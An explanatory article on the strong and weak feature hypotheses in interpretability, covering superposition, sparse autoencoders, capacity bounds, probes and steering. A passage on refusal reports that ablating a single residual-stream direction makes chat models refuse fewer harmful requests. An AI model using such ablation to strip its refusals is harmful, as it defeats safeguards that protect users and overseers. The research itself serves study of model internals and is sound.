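# The strong feature hypothesis: whether all neural network computation decomposes into sparse linear features

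## Background: activations, directions and sparse dictionaries

The strong feature hypothesis is the claim that every internal state of a neural network is a sum of a few fixed directions, each representing one feature, and that the network computes only by operating on these features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in Arabic". There is far more evidence for the weaker claim that some features correspond to directions. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the two claims and argued against the strong one in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

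The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a complete list of a network's features would help researchers establish that the network will never behave in certain harmful ways. Smith doubts that listing features is a good strategy if the strong hypothesis is false.

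### Layers, activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in a layer's output comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 that receives inputs of 0.6 and 0.3 computes 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so its output is 0.4. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.6, so its output is 0.

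An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, so each activation vector in that layer is a point in 512 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space and represents a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

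Many neurons respond to more than one feature, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sometimes the explanation is harmless, because the features may lie along directions tilted away from the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features on perpendicular axes. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but reversing the rotation fully recovers them. The more troublesome explanation is that the layer holds more features than it has neurons.

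Most of the evidence in this debate comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Its layers contain two kinds of sublayer. Attention brings in information from other positions, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of ordinary neurons like the one above. Neither replaces the vector at a position. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one:

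$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \text{sublayer}(h_{\text{old}})$$

with attention also taking the other positions as input. This running sum is the residual stream. Interpretability researchers owe the picture largely to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that features need not add up just because the architecture contains so much addition. If someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at one layer, the later sublayers receive a changed input, pass it through nonlinear functions and add something different from what they would have added before. The change at the end is neither $v$ nor any simple function of $v$. Whether features behave additively must therefore be tested by experiment.

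### Linear probes and steering

Researchers have two basic tools for testing whether a direction has anything to do with a feature. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector $h$:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + b$$

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activation vectors for inputs with known labels, such as film reviews marked favourable or unfavourable, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the score predicts the label. If the probe also works on new inputs, the feature is linearly readable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features with reported linear representations, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books.

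A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature, because the researcher chose the weights $w$ and later layers may not compute the same sum. Steering goes further by changing the network's state. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction being tested and $\alpha$ scales the change, then runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the original. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes work from 2023 that shifted the text of several language models from negative to positive sentiment.

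Shi and colleagues place such results on a scale of six levels. At the second level, a feature's value can be read accurately from the activation vector. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the sixth, an account in terms of features predicts the network's internal activity and output under changes not used to fit the account. Proving the strong feature hypothesis would require something like the sixth level for the whole network, so a long list of good probes is far from enough.

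### Superposition and interference

A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the idea that the model stores the extra features by using directions that are not all perpendicular, which works as long as few features are active at once.

The smallest example stores two features in a single number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the values of two features, which are never negative and rarely both positive. The network stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. It then estimates $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

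| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Stored number $h$ | Reading of $f_1$ | Reading of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is active but wrong when both are, an error called interference. In the third row, the first feature reads too low and the second reads as zero. In the last row, the two features cancel, so the stored number is the same as if neither were active, and no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart.

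Whether sharing one number between two features reduces error depends on how often both are on at once. Shi and colleagues work this out for features that are either 0 or 1 and switch on independently with probability $p$. The shared code fails only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. It then misreads both, so its expected squared error is $2p^2$. Using the number for $f_1$ alone and always reading $f_2$ as 0 gives an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is on 1 percent of the time, sharing reduces the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty.

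This result depends on the ReLU. Half of the variation in $h$ comes from $f_2$, so the best linear estimate of $f_1$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe would therefore get a mediocre score, even though a single ReLU recovers $f_1$ almost perfectly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the general point that a network may store features as a sum of directions even if a weighted sum cannot recover their values.

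With more dimensions the arithmetic has the same form. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length 1, the activation vector is $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, and reading along direction $i$ gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The first term is the wanted value and the rest is interference. Each interference term is small if the two features' directions are nearly perpendicular, and zero if the other feature is inactive. High-dimensional spaces contain very many nearly perpendicular directions, and sparse features are inactive most of the time. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can then remove much of the remaining interference.

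Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such codes without anyone designing them. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, when the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active 5 percent of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. The evidence is unusually clear because the experimenters made the features and could check every one. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about extending the result to language models, where it does not automatically apply because nobody knows the features in advance.

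### Sparse autoencoders

If a trained network stores its features in superposition, the task is to find their directions from the activation vectors alone. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. Given many data points, the goal is to find a set of vectors (the dictionary, whose entries are called atoms) such that every point is approximately a sum of a few of them. Interpretability researchers most often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activation vectors of the large one.

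In the version of Bricken and colleagues it has two steps. An encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases, and each $d_i$ is an atom, a direction of length 1 in the large network's activation space. Each learned unit, with its atom $d_i$ and its activation value $f_i$, is called a latent. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models, adopted that word to distinguish the learned units from the features the model may actually use.

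Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over the data:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is the sparsity (L1) penalty, which adds up the values of the active latents, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives reconstructions that use fewer latents but have larger errors. The atoms need a fixed length because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by making each $f_i$ tiny and its atom correspondingly long.

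Variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. Some keep only the $K$ largest values of $f$, and others set every value below a threshold to zero. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also mentions versions that replace the reconstruction term with a measure of how much the large network's output changes when $\hat{x}$ is substituted for $x$. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains an encoder and a decoder on a reconstruction term plus a sparsity penalty.

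Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors from their layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The largest dictionary had about 34 million atoms, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

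Researchers hope that the atoms are the basic directions from which the network composes everything else. A person should be able to say when a good atom is active, and changing its activation should affect the output in a way that fits that description. The loss measures only the accuracy and sparsity of the reconstruction, so researchers have to check for both properties afterwards. Bricken and colleagues explicitly took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Researchers disagree about how far trained dictionaries fulfill the hope.

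Bricken and colleagues chose this simple method partly because they worried that more powerful dictionary learning algorithms might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An encoder made of one weighted sum and a ReLU closely resembles the network's own MLP layers, so the features it recovers are plausibly available to the network too.

### Origins of the linear representation hypothesis

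The idea that meaning lies along directions became popular with word vectors, lists of numbers that a language model learns for each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on these vectors could reflect relationships between meanings. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". However, Lee and colleagues recall that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies on an early test but fewer than 30 percent on a larger one. Sparse dictionaries came separately from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s. Neuroscientists usually think of neurons as a sparse code for the outside world, while interpretability researchers look for a sparse code hidden in the neurons. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues combined word vectors with sparse coding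 when they proposed that the vector of a word with several meanings is a superposition of one vector per meaning.

Elhage and colleagues gave these ideas their present form in 2022. They defined a representation as linear "if features correspond to directions in activation space". When several features are active, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The features themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, since only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. They also conceded that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

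Lee and colleagues traced the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper about whether people picture numbers along an imaginary line, and to a 2001 paper on animal cognition. Its current meaning and popularity date from the 2022 paper. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Researchers still disagree about what "linear" requires, for instance whether one feature may take up several dimensions. The popular short version, that networks represent features as directions, also doesn't specify whether it means all features or only some.

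## The strong claim: every activation is a sparse sum of feature directions

The strong claim covers all features. For an input $x$, let $a(x)$ be the activation vector at one layer. The claim is that the layer has a fixed list of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ such that, for every input,

$$a(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e(x)$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$, and $e(x)$ is whatever is left over. A sparse autoencoder produces an equation of the same form, with $e(x)$ as its reconstruction error. But anyone can fit a sparse autoencoder to any set of vectors, whereas the strong claim concerns a decomposition that the network itself uses.

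### The four parts of the claim

Without further conditions, the equation rules nothing out, because $e(x)$ can absorb any difference between $a(x)$ and the sum of features. Completeness means that $e(x)$ is small and that removing it leaves the network's output almost unchanged. The second condition is needed because an $e(x)$ with 1 percent of the squared length of $a(x)$ would still matter if later layers amplified it.

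Sparsity means that few of the values $f_i(x)$ are nonzero on any one input. One-dimensionality means that each feature has a single direction and a single value, so it can vary only along a line. The remaining condition is that later layers use only the feature values in their computation and represent their results as new features in the same format.

For example, suppose a layer has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "this text is in French" and "this text is a question", with values 0.9 and 0.6, and $b$ is zero. A ReLU neuron in the next layer adds its readings along the two directions and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. On French text that isn't a question, the total is −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0. The neuron detects French questions, and its output depends only on the two feature values. The claim allows nonlinear operations like this one, but it would fail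 if the neuron also picked up a useful signal from $e(x)$.

The condition on computation matters most, because a dictionary can satisfy the others without revealing anything about the network. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* credits Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, with the observation that a wide enough dictionary could hold one atom for every data point. It would then reconstruct each data point perfectly with only one active atom. Smith added in the discussion of the essay that a feature, under the hypothesis, is a direction with a specific function in the model. A mechanism that is hard to express in such directions is therefore evidence against the claim.

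Smith defines the weak and strong versions in terms of features instead of activation vectors. In the weak version, "some or many" of the features that networks use are atoms, and in the strong version, "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. The bracketed words allow exceptions, which matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use the claim to guarantee safety.

### Atoms and single meanings

Many papers use "feature" both for a direction and for the property it represents. Smith calls the direction an atom and keeps "feature" for the property. Separating the two reveals another assumption, distinct from the strong claim, that each variable the network represents has one meaning that a person can state. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption.

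The strong claim could hold even if some features correspond to nothing in the input or output. Suppose a network repeats an internal procedure several times while processing one token and keeps count along one direction. That counter would be a valid feature with a definite role in the computation, but a person who collected the texts that activate it would probably find no common theme. Smith sees no reason why networks should lack such variables, unless they can only perform shallow computations.

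A network could also represent concepts with clear meanings without giving each one a direction. For example, it could list the concepts present in a text, storing each as a catalogue number with a strength beside it, so that "dog" would have an entry but no direction of its own. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that codes of this type can be very compact but fragile. A small error in a catalogue number turns one concept into an unrelated one, while a small error in a sum of directions only changes the feature values slightly. Training by small adjustments also has trouble finding a catalogue code.

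If both assumptions hold, a large enough catalogue of labelled atoms completely describes the network. Smith has doubts about the labels. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". Labels may also depend on context. In small language models from the Pythia family, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. For many of these latents, the examples with the highest activations across the whole dataset suggested a more specific role. Someone who labelled the latents from those examples alone would have missed their role in the relative-clause sentences.

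Researchers commonly judge latents by whether their activating examples look coherent, a test that a loop counter would fail. Smith also appeals to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. This argument is weaker because a network built without a prescribed structure could still learn a simple one. These doubts don't affect the linear part of the claim, because an atom can have a precise function that is hard to put into words.

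### Who has held the claim

Elhage and colleagues came close to the strong claim in 2022, when they settled on defining features as properties that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". They had also considered counting any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and counting only properties that people understand, which might exclude a chemical regularity discovered by a protein-folding model. Smith points out that the definition they chose makes sense only if the world divides into such properties and a large network would give each its own atom. But Elhage and colleagues called the definition slightly circular, said they were not overly attached to it, and hypothesised only that linear representation is widespread.

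Elhage and colleagues planned to rule out harmful behaviour by listing every feature in a network. Without superposition, a researcher could compile the list by going through the neurons. Superposition prevents this, so they described any method that recovers the full list as a solution to superposition. With that list, a researcher could begin to argue that certain kinds of circuit don't exist anywhere in the network, including kinds nobody had thought to look for.

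That argument works only if harmful behaviour has to depend on features on the list. If a network can deceive people using something that isn't an atom, a complete list of atoms will not reveal the deception. Smith therefore separates existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. The weak claim is enough to find one example of a worrying representation, but guaranteeing that none exists requires both the strong claim and readable labels.

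A longer list of features may not be better. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour atoms and three shape atoms. An oversized dictionary could instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This would hide the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately.

In July 2024 Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at Anthropic, set out the remaining obstacles to understanding neural networks. Smith found it hard to interpret the accompanying picture as anything other than the strong feature hypothesis. Yet in his notes in the same issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah dropped the requirement that features be one-dimensional. He wrote that the 2022 definition had conflated this with a separate claim, that features add and scale. Most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features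 had several dimensions, but it would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale. Olah also argued that Claude's knowledge of small San Francisco coffee shops implied at least a hundred times as many features as a dictionary of 13 million had found. Smith replies that this follows only if a network needs a separate feature for each thing it knows.

It is unclear how many people believed the whole claim. Smith conceded in the essay that perhaps no individual researcher held it strongly, but argued that popular methods and plans depended on it. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the view had been extremely widespread and influential in interpretability, although people rarely spelled it out, and that it had since receded. Smith also called it "SAE realism", after sparse autoencoders, and thought the essay should have said outright that the hypothesis was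 wrong.

According to the review, an infinite regress is probably fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, Smith asks, "how does the concept feature understand the concept?" The explanation must eventually end in a mechanism that doesn't itself understand anything, so some knowledge may never be explicitly represented. Smith finds it more defensible to claim only that atoms are the network's main internal format, without fixed meanings, but is sceptical of that too. Smith still considers sparse autoencoders useful as approximations and exploratory tools.

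Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team reported a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has prioritised work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the increasing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. Because these reasons are about urgency, the change in priorities is only weak evidence against the strong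 claim.

### The case for the claim

The best theoretical argument is that storing features as directions suits the way networks compute. Elhage and colleagues observe that linear functions account for the vast majority of a network's arithmetic. A neuron that matches a pattern naturally produces a larger output for a closer match, and that output is already a value along a direction. Any neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored this way with one weighted sum, while a more complicated code might take several layers to unpack. Directions also help a network generalise, because once later weights respond correctly to the "French" direction, they can do so in French texts on subjects that never came up in training.

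Directions also help determine when a neuron switches on. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $c$ switches on when $w \cdot a + c$ rises above zero. The boundary between off and on is flat and perpendicular to $w$, so only the component of $a$ along $w$ affects whether the neuron is on.

Sparsity seems to be a fact about the world, since most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences. Elhage and colleagues note that language models had learned about several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned far less than once per million tokens. Features this rare are well suited to superposition.

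These arguments make it likely that networks use linear features, but they don't show that all features are linear. The amount of linear arithmetic in a network is a poor measure of its importance, because without nonlinear steps the network would reduce to a single linear function, however many layers it had. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks could use nonlinear codes, but expect them to be inefficient. The argument from decisions gives one direction per neuron, but it doesn't show that only a few of the resulting features are active at once, or that nothing outside them matters.

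### How many features fit in a layer

The strong claim also needs enough room. If a layer of a few thousand neurons had to represent millions of features so that later neurons could read each of them, interference might make this impossible. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, works out how wide the layer has to be. Suppose there are $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most $k$ are active on any input. The layer has $n$ neurons and stores each feature $j$ along a direction $d_j$. A later neuron reads feature $i$ with a vector $r_i$ and obtains

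$$\text{reading}_i = \sum_j f_j\, (r_i \cdot d_j)$$

The reading vector does not have to match the storage direction. If the layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the two directions overlap. But the vector (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly and (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. Garg and colleagues prove that with many features, a storage direction and its reading vector can even be almost perpendicular. "The direction of a feature" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies the storage direction or the reading vector. The ambiguity disappears only when both vectors have lengths close to 1, because they must then nearly coincide.

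Random directions are good enough even if every reading must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every possible combination of $k$ active features. Two random unit vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the worst case, the errors from all $k$ active features have the same sign and add up to about $k/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping this total below $\varepsilon$ takes a width of about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, and a further factor of $\log m$ ensures that no pair among the $m$ features overlaps too much. A width of order $k^2 \log m$ is therefore sufficient for a fixed $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is also fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

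The harder half of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better. In the table of all the numbers $r_i \cdot d_j$, the diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the rest should be close to zero. A known theorem implies that a large table of this kind must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry if the space has too few dimensions. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large subset of the features, which shows that each subset contains at least one interfering pair. A counting argument then shows that some feature has at least $2k$ others that each disturb its reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of these shift the reading the same way, so switching on those $k$ together produces an error above $\varepsilon$. The width must therefore be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$.

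Adding a bias and a ReLU to the reader doesn't noticeably improve this bound. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation vector can work with a width of only about $k\log(m/k)$, but the search takes a long calculation, while a neuron computes only a single weighted sum.

Vompa analyzes typical inputs instead of the worst case. If the interfering terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and $k$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $k/\sqrt{n}$. A width of order $k \log m$ is then enough to keep the chance of a large error low. Simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions agreed well with the theory. However, the proof assumes random directions that are independent of which features are active and what values they take. Features in real text occur together in patterns, as "Christmas" and "December" do, and a trained network may arrange their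 directions accordingly.

The difference between the bounds is large at a realistic scale. Treating the 34 million atoms of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary as true features, for the sake of illustration, with 300 active at once and all unknown constants set to 1, gives these figures:

| What the reader must achieve | Width grows like | With $k$ = 300 and $m$ = 34 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery by a nonlinear search | $k \log(m/k)$ | 3,500 |
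| Linear readings, typical inputs | $k \log m$ | 5,200 |
| Linear readings, every input | between $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ and $k^2 \log m$ | 180,000 to 1.6 million |

The constants can be large, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. Vompa's explicit formula, with an error tolerance of one half, a 1 percent chance of failure and no other noise, gives about 54,000 dimensions instead of 5,200. Even so, the table suggests that if a model has this many features, it probably can't read all of them reliably in every combination. It would have to rely on bad combinations being rare, or on more than one layer of decoding.

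A capacity proof answers an objection to the strong claim but isn't evidence for it. Garg and colleagues assume that activation vectors are sums of feature directions, and ask how many features could then fit. Their directions come from a random construction, not a trained network. Showing that the features fit also leaves open what resources a network needs to compute them, since a next layer with $n$ neurons takes only $n$ weighted sums, far fewer than the number of features it could in principle read.

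Networks may also respond to a shortage of neurons by learning coarser concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes retraining improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks didn't pack unrelated concepts together. They had, for example, one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Cammarata had helped to find the circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons, an early and influential example of superposition. He now calls that interpretation a mistake, because no later neuron uses the combination.

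Cammarata also reports that about 90 percent of the neuron responses examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The figure is preliminary and depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single function. In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions fit them. A neuron is a direction, so these findings are compatible with much of the strong claim, but they weaken the case that networks must store far more features than they have neurons.

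## The weak claim: some concepts are directions

The weak claim is hard to refute because it covers only some of the features a network uses, so a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. The claim is therefore only as informative as the individual cases that support it, and "linear" means different things in different cases.

### Three meanings of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses in which a concept can be linear. In the subspace sense, a concept is linear if the vectors for pairs of words that differ only in that concept all differ in the same direction. For the concept male/female, this means that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a concept is linear if a linear probe can read its value. In the intervention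 sense, it is linear if steering can change its value without changing unrelated concepts.

Park and colleagues prove that the three are connected at the end of a language model. There the model has turned the text so far into a vector $\lambda$, and it holds a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability of $y$ coming next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$, so

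$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the difference for every male/female pair is a positive multiple of one direction $\gamma_W$, the right-hand side is always a multiple of $\lambda \cdot \gamma_W$, so $\gamma_W$ works as a linear probe for all the pairs. Steering needs a second vector, whose dot product is positive with $\gamma_W$ and zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding this vector to $\lambda$ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

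The reading vector and the steering vector are generally different. Training constrains only the products $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$, so stretching all the word vectors and shrinking $\lambda$ to match would not change any prediction. Ordinary angles between word vectors therefore have no guaranteed meaning. Park and colleagues choose a geometry in which independent concepts are perpendicular, and use it to calculate the steering vector from the reading vector. In their tests, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly perpendicular.

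The experiments used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, most of them from an existing set of word analogies. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs lined up much better than random pairs did. A French/Spanish direction calculated from word pairs also separated French from Spanish passages in Wikipedia, which the male/female direction could not do. Adding more and more of the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

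The theory covers only the last layer, where the model multiplies the activation vector by the word vectors. Lee and colleagues observe that probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. The method also needs pairs of single words. Truthfulness has no such pairs, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out, so the evidence for a truth direction has to come from other methods.

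### Refusal, truth, emotion and place

Refusal illustrates the intervention sense well. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that removing one direction from the residual stream made chat models refuse fewer harmful requests, and amplifying it made them refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues repeated the experiment for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. They averaged the activation vectors in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for 32 prompts that the model should decline, then subtracted the average for 32 harmless prompts.

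The 11 directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (parallel directions have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0). Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused requests, including harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. A single direction can therefore control refusal without containing everything the model represents about it.

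The best evidence that truth is a direction is that probes transfer between subjects. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of their success the wording alone could explain, using classifiers given only the text, not the model's activations. These classifiers were right 97 to 99 percent of the time on statements comparing two numbers, so a probe's high score on those statements is little evidence that it detects truth. But when Garg trained a text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49 percent, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97 percent on the same test. They must have picked up something that correct comparisons and correct translations share, and truth is the obvious candidate.

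A more recent example is emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions without the text naming it. To get a direction for each emotion, they took the average activation over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over the other emotions' stories. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering along these directions changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves.

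The steering matters more here than the decoding, because emotions can often be decoded from a story's words alone. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried to decode 12 emotions from similar stories using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to rank a story with the right emotion above one with a different emotion 84 to 88 percent of the time. Stories about grief share vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears.

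Place and time are the best-known examples and the hardest to interpret. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the Llama-2 models' activations for the names of places and historical figures. The probes explained 88 to 91 percent of the variance in coordinates and 79 to 84 percent of the variance in year of death. Barenholtz reached only 50 to 59 percent for coordinates and 42 to 57 percent for year of death with static word vectors, so the language models clearly add information.

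Much of the probe's accuracy comes from sorting places into the right country. Guessing the average location of a place's country explains 96 percent of the variance. Within countries, the correlation between true latitude and the prediction from Llama-2-7B was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, the probe's predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average position for every place. These results support the claim that a linear probe can read a place's rough location, but they are poor evidence for a latitude axis that works across the globe.

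### Rare relations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the conditions under which linear structure appears. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Let $s$ be the vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and $o$ the final vector from which the model produces "trumpet". The relation counts as linear if one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ give

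$$o \approx W s + b$$

for every musician. The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. They then used the result to edit $s$, for instance so that the model would say Miles Davis plays the guitar, and recorded how often such edits worked.

The models were OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, whose training text is public, so it was possible to count how often each subject and object appeared together. The edits worked better when they appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The average success rate passed 90 percent for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together about 1,000 times in the training text for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether training reached that count early or late.

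Below the threshold, a model can recall facts that this method fails to capture. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for a star 84 percent of the time, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether uncommon concepts are less often linear or just harder to find with current methods. A linear relation is also a stricter requirement than a direction, since the model could have a direction for "in the constellation Boötes" even if no single matrix maps every star to its constellation. Still, the result makes it risky to generalise from capitals and currencies to every fact a model can recall.

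### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe sometimes succeeds because the answer is already evident in the input. Probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2's activations are 94 to 98 percent accurate. Pranjal Garg found that a classifier given only the text of the conversation is 92 to 98 percent accurate, because the role-played users had been written to reveal these attributes. The model may well represent them, but the probes' accuracy isn't enough to show that it does.

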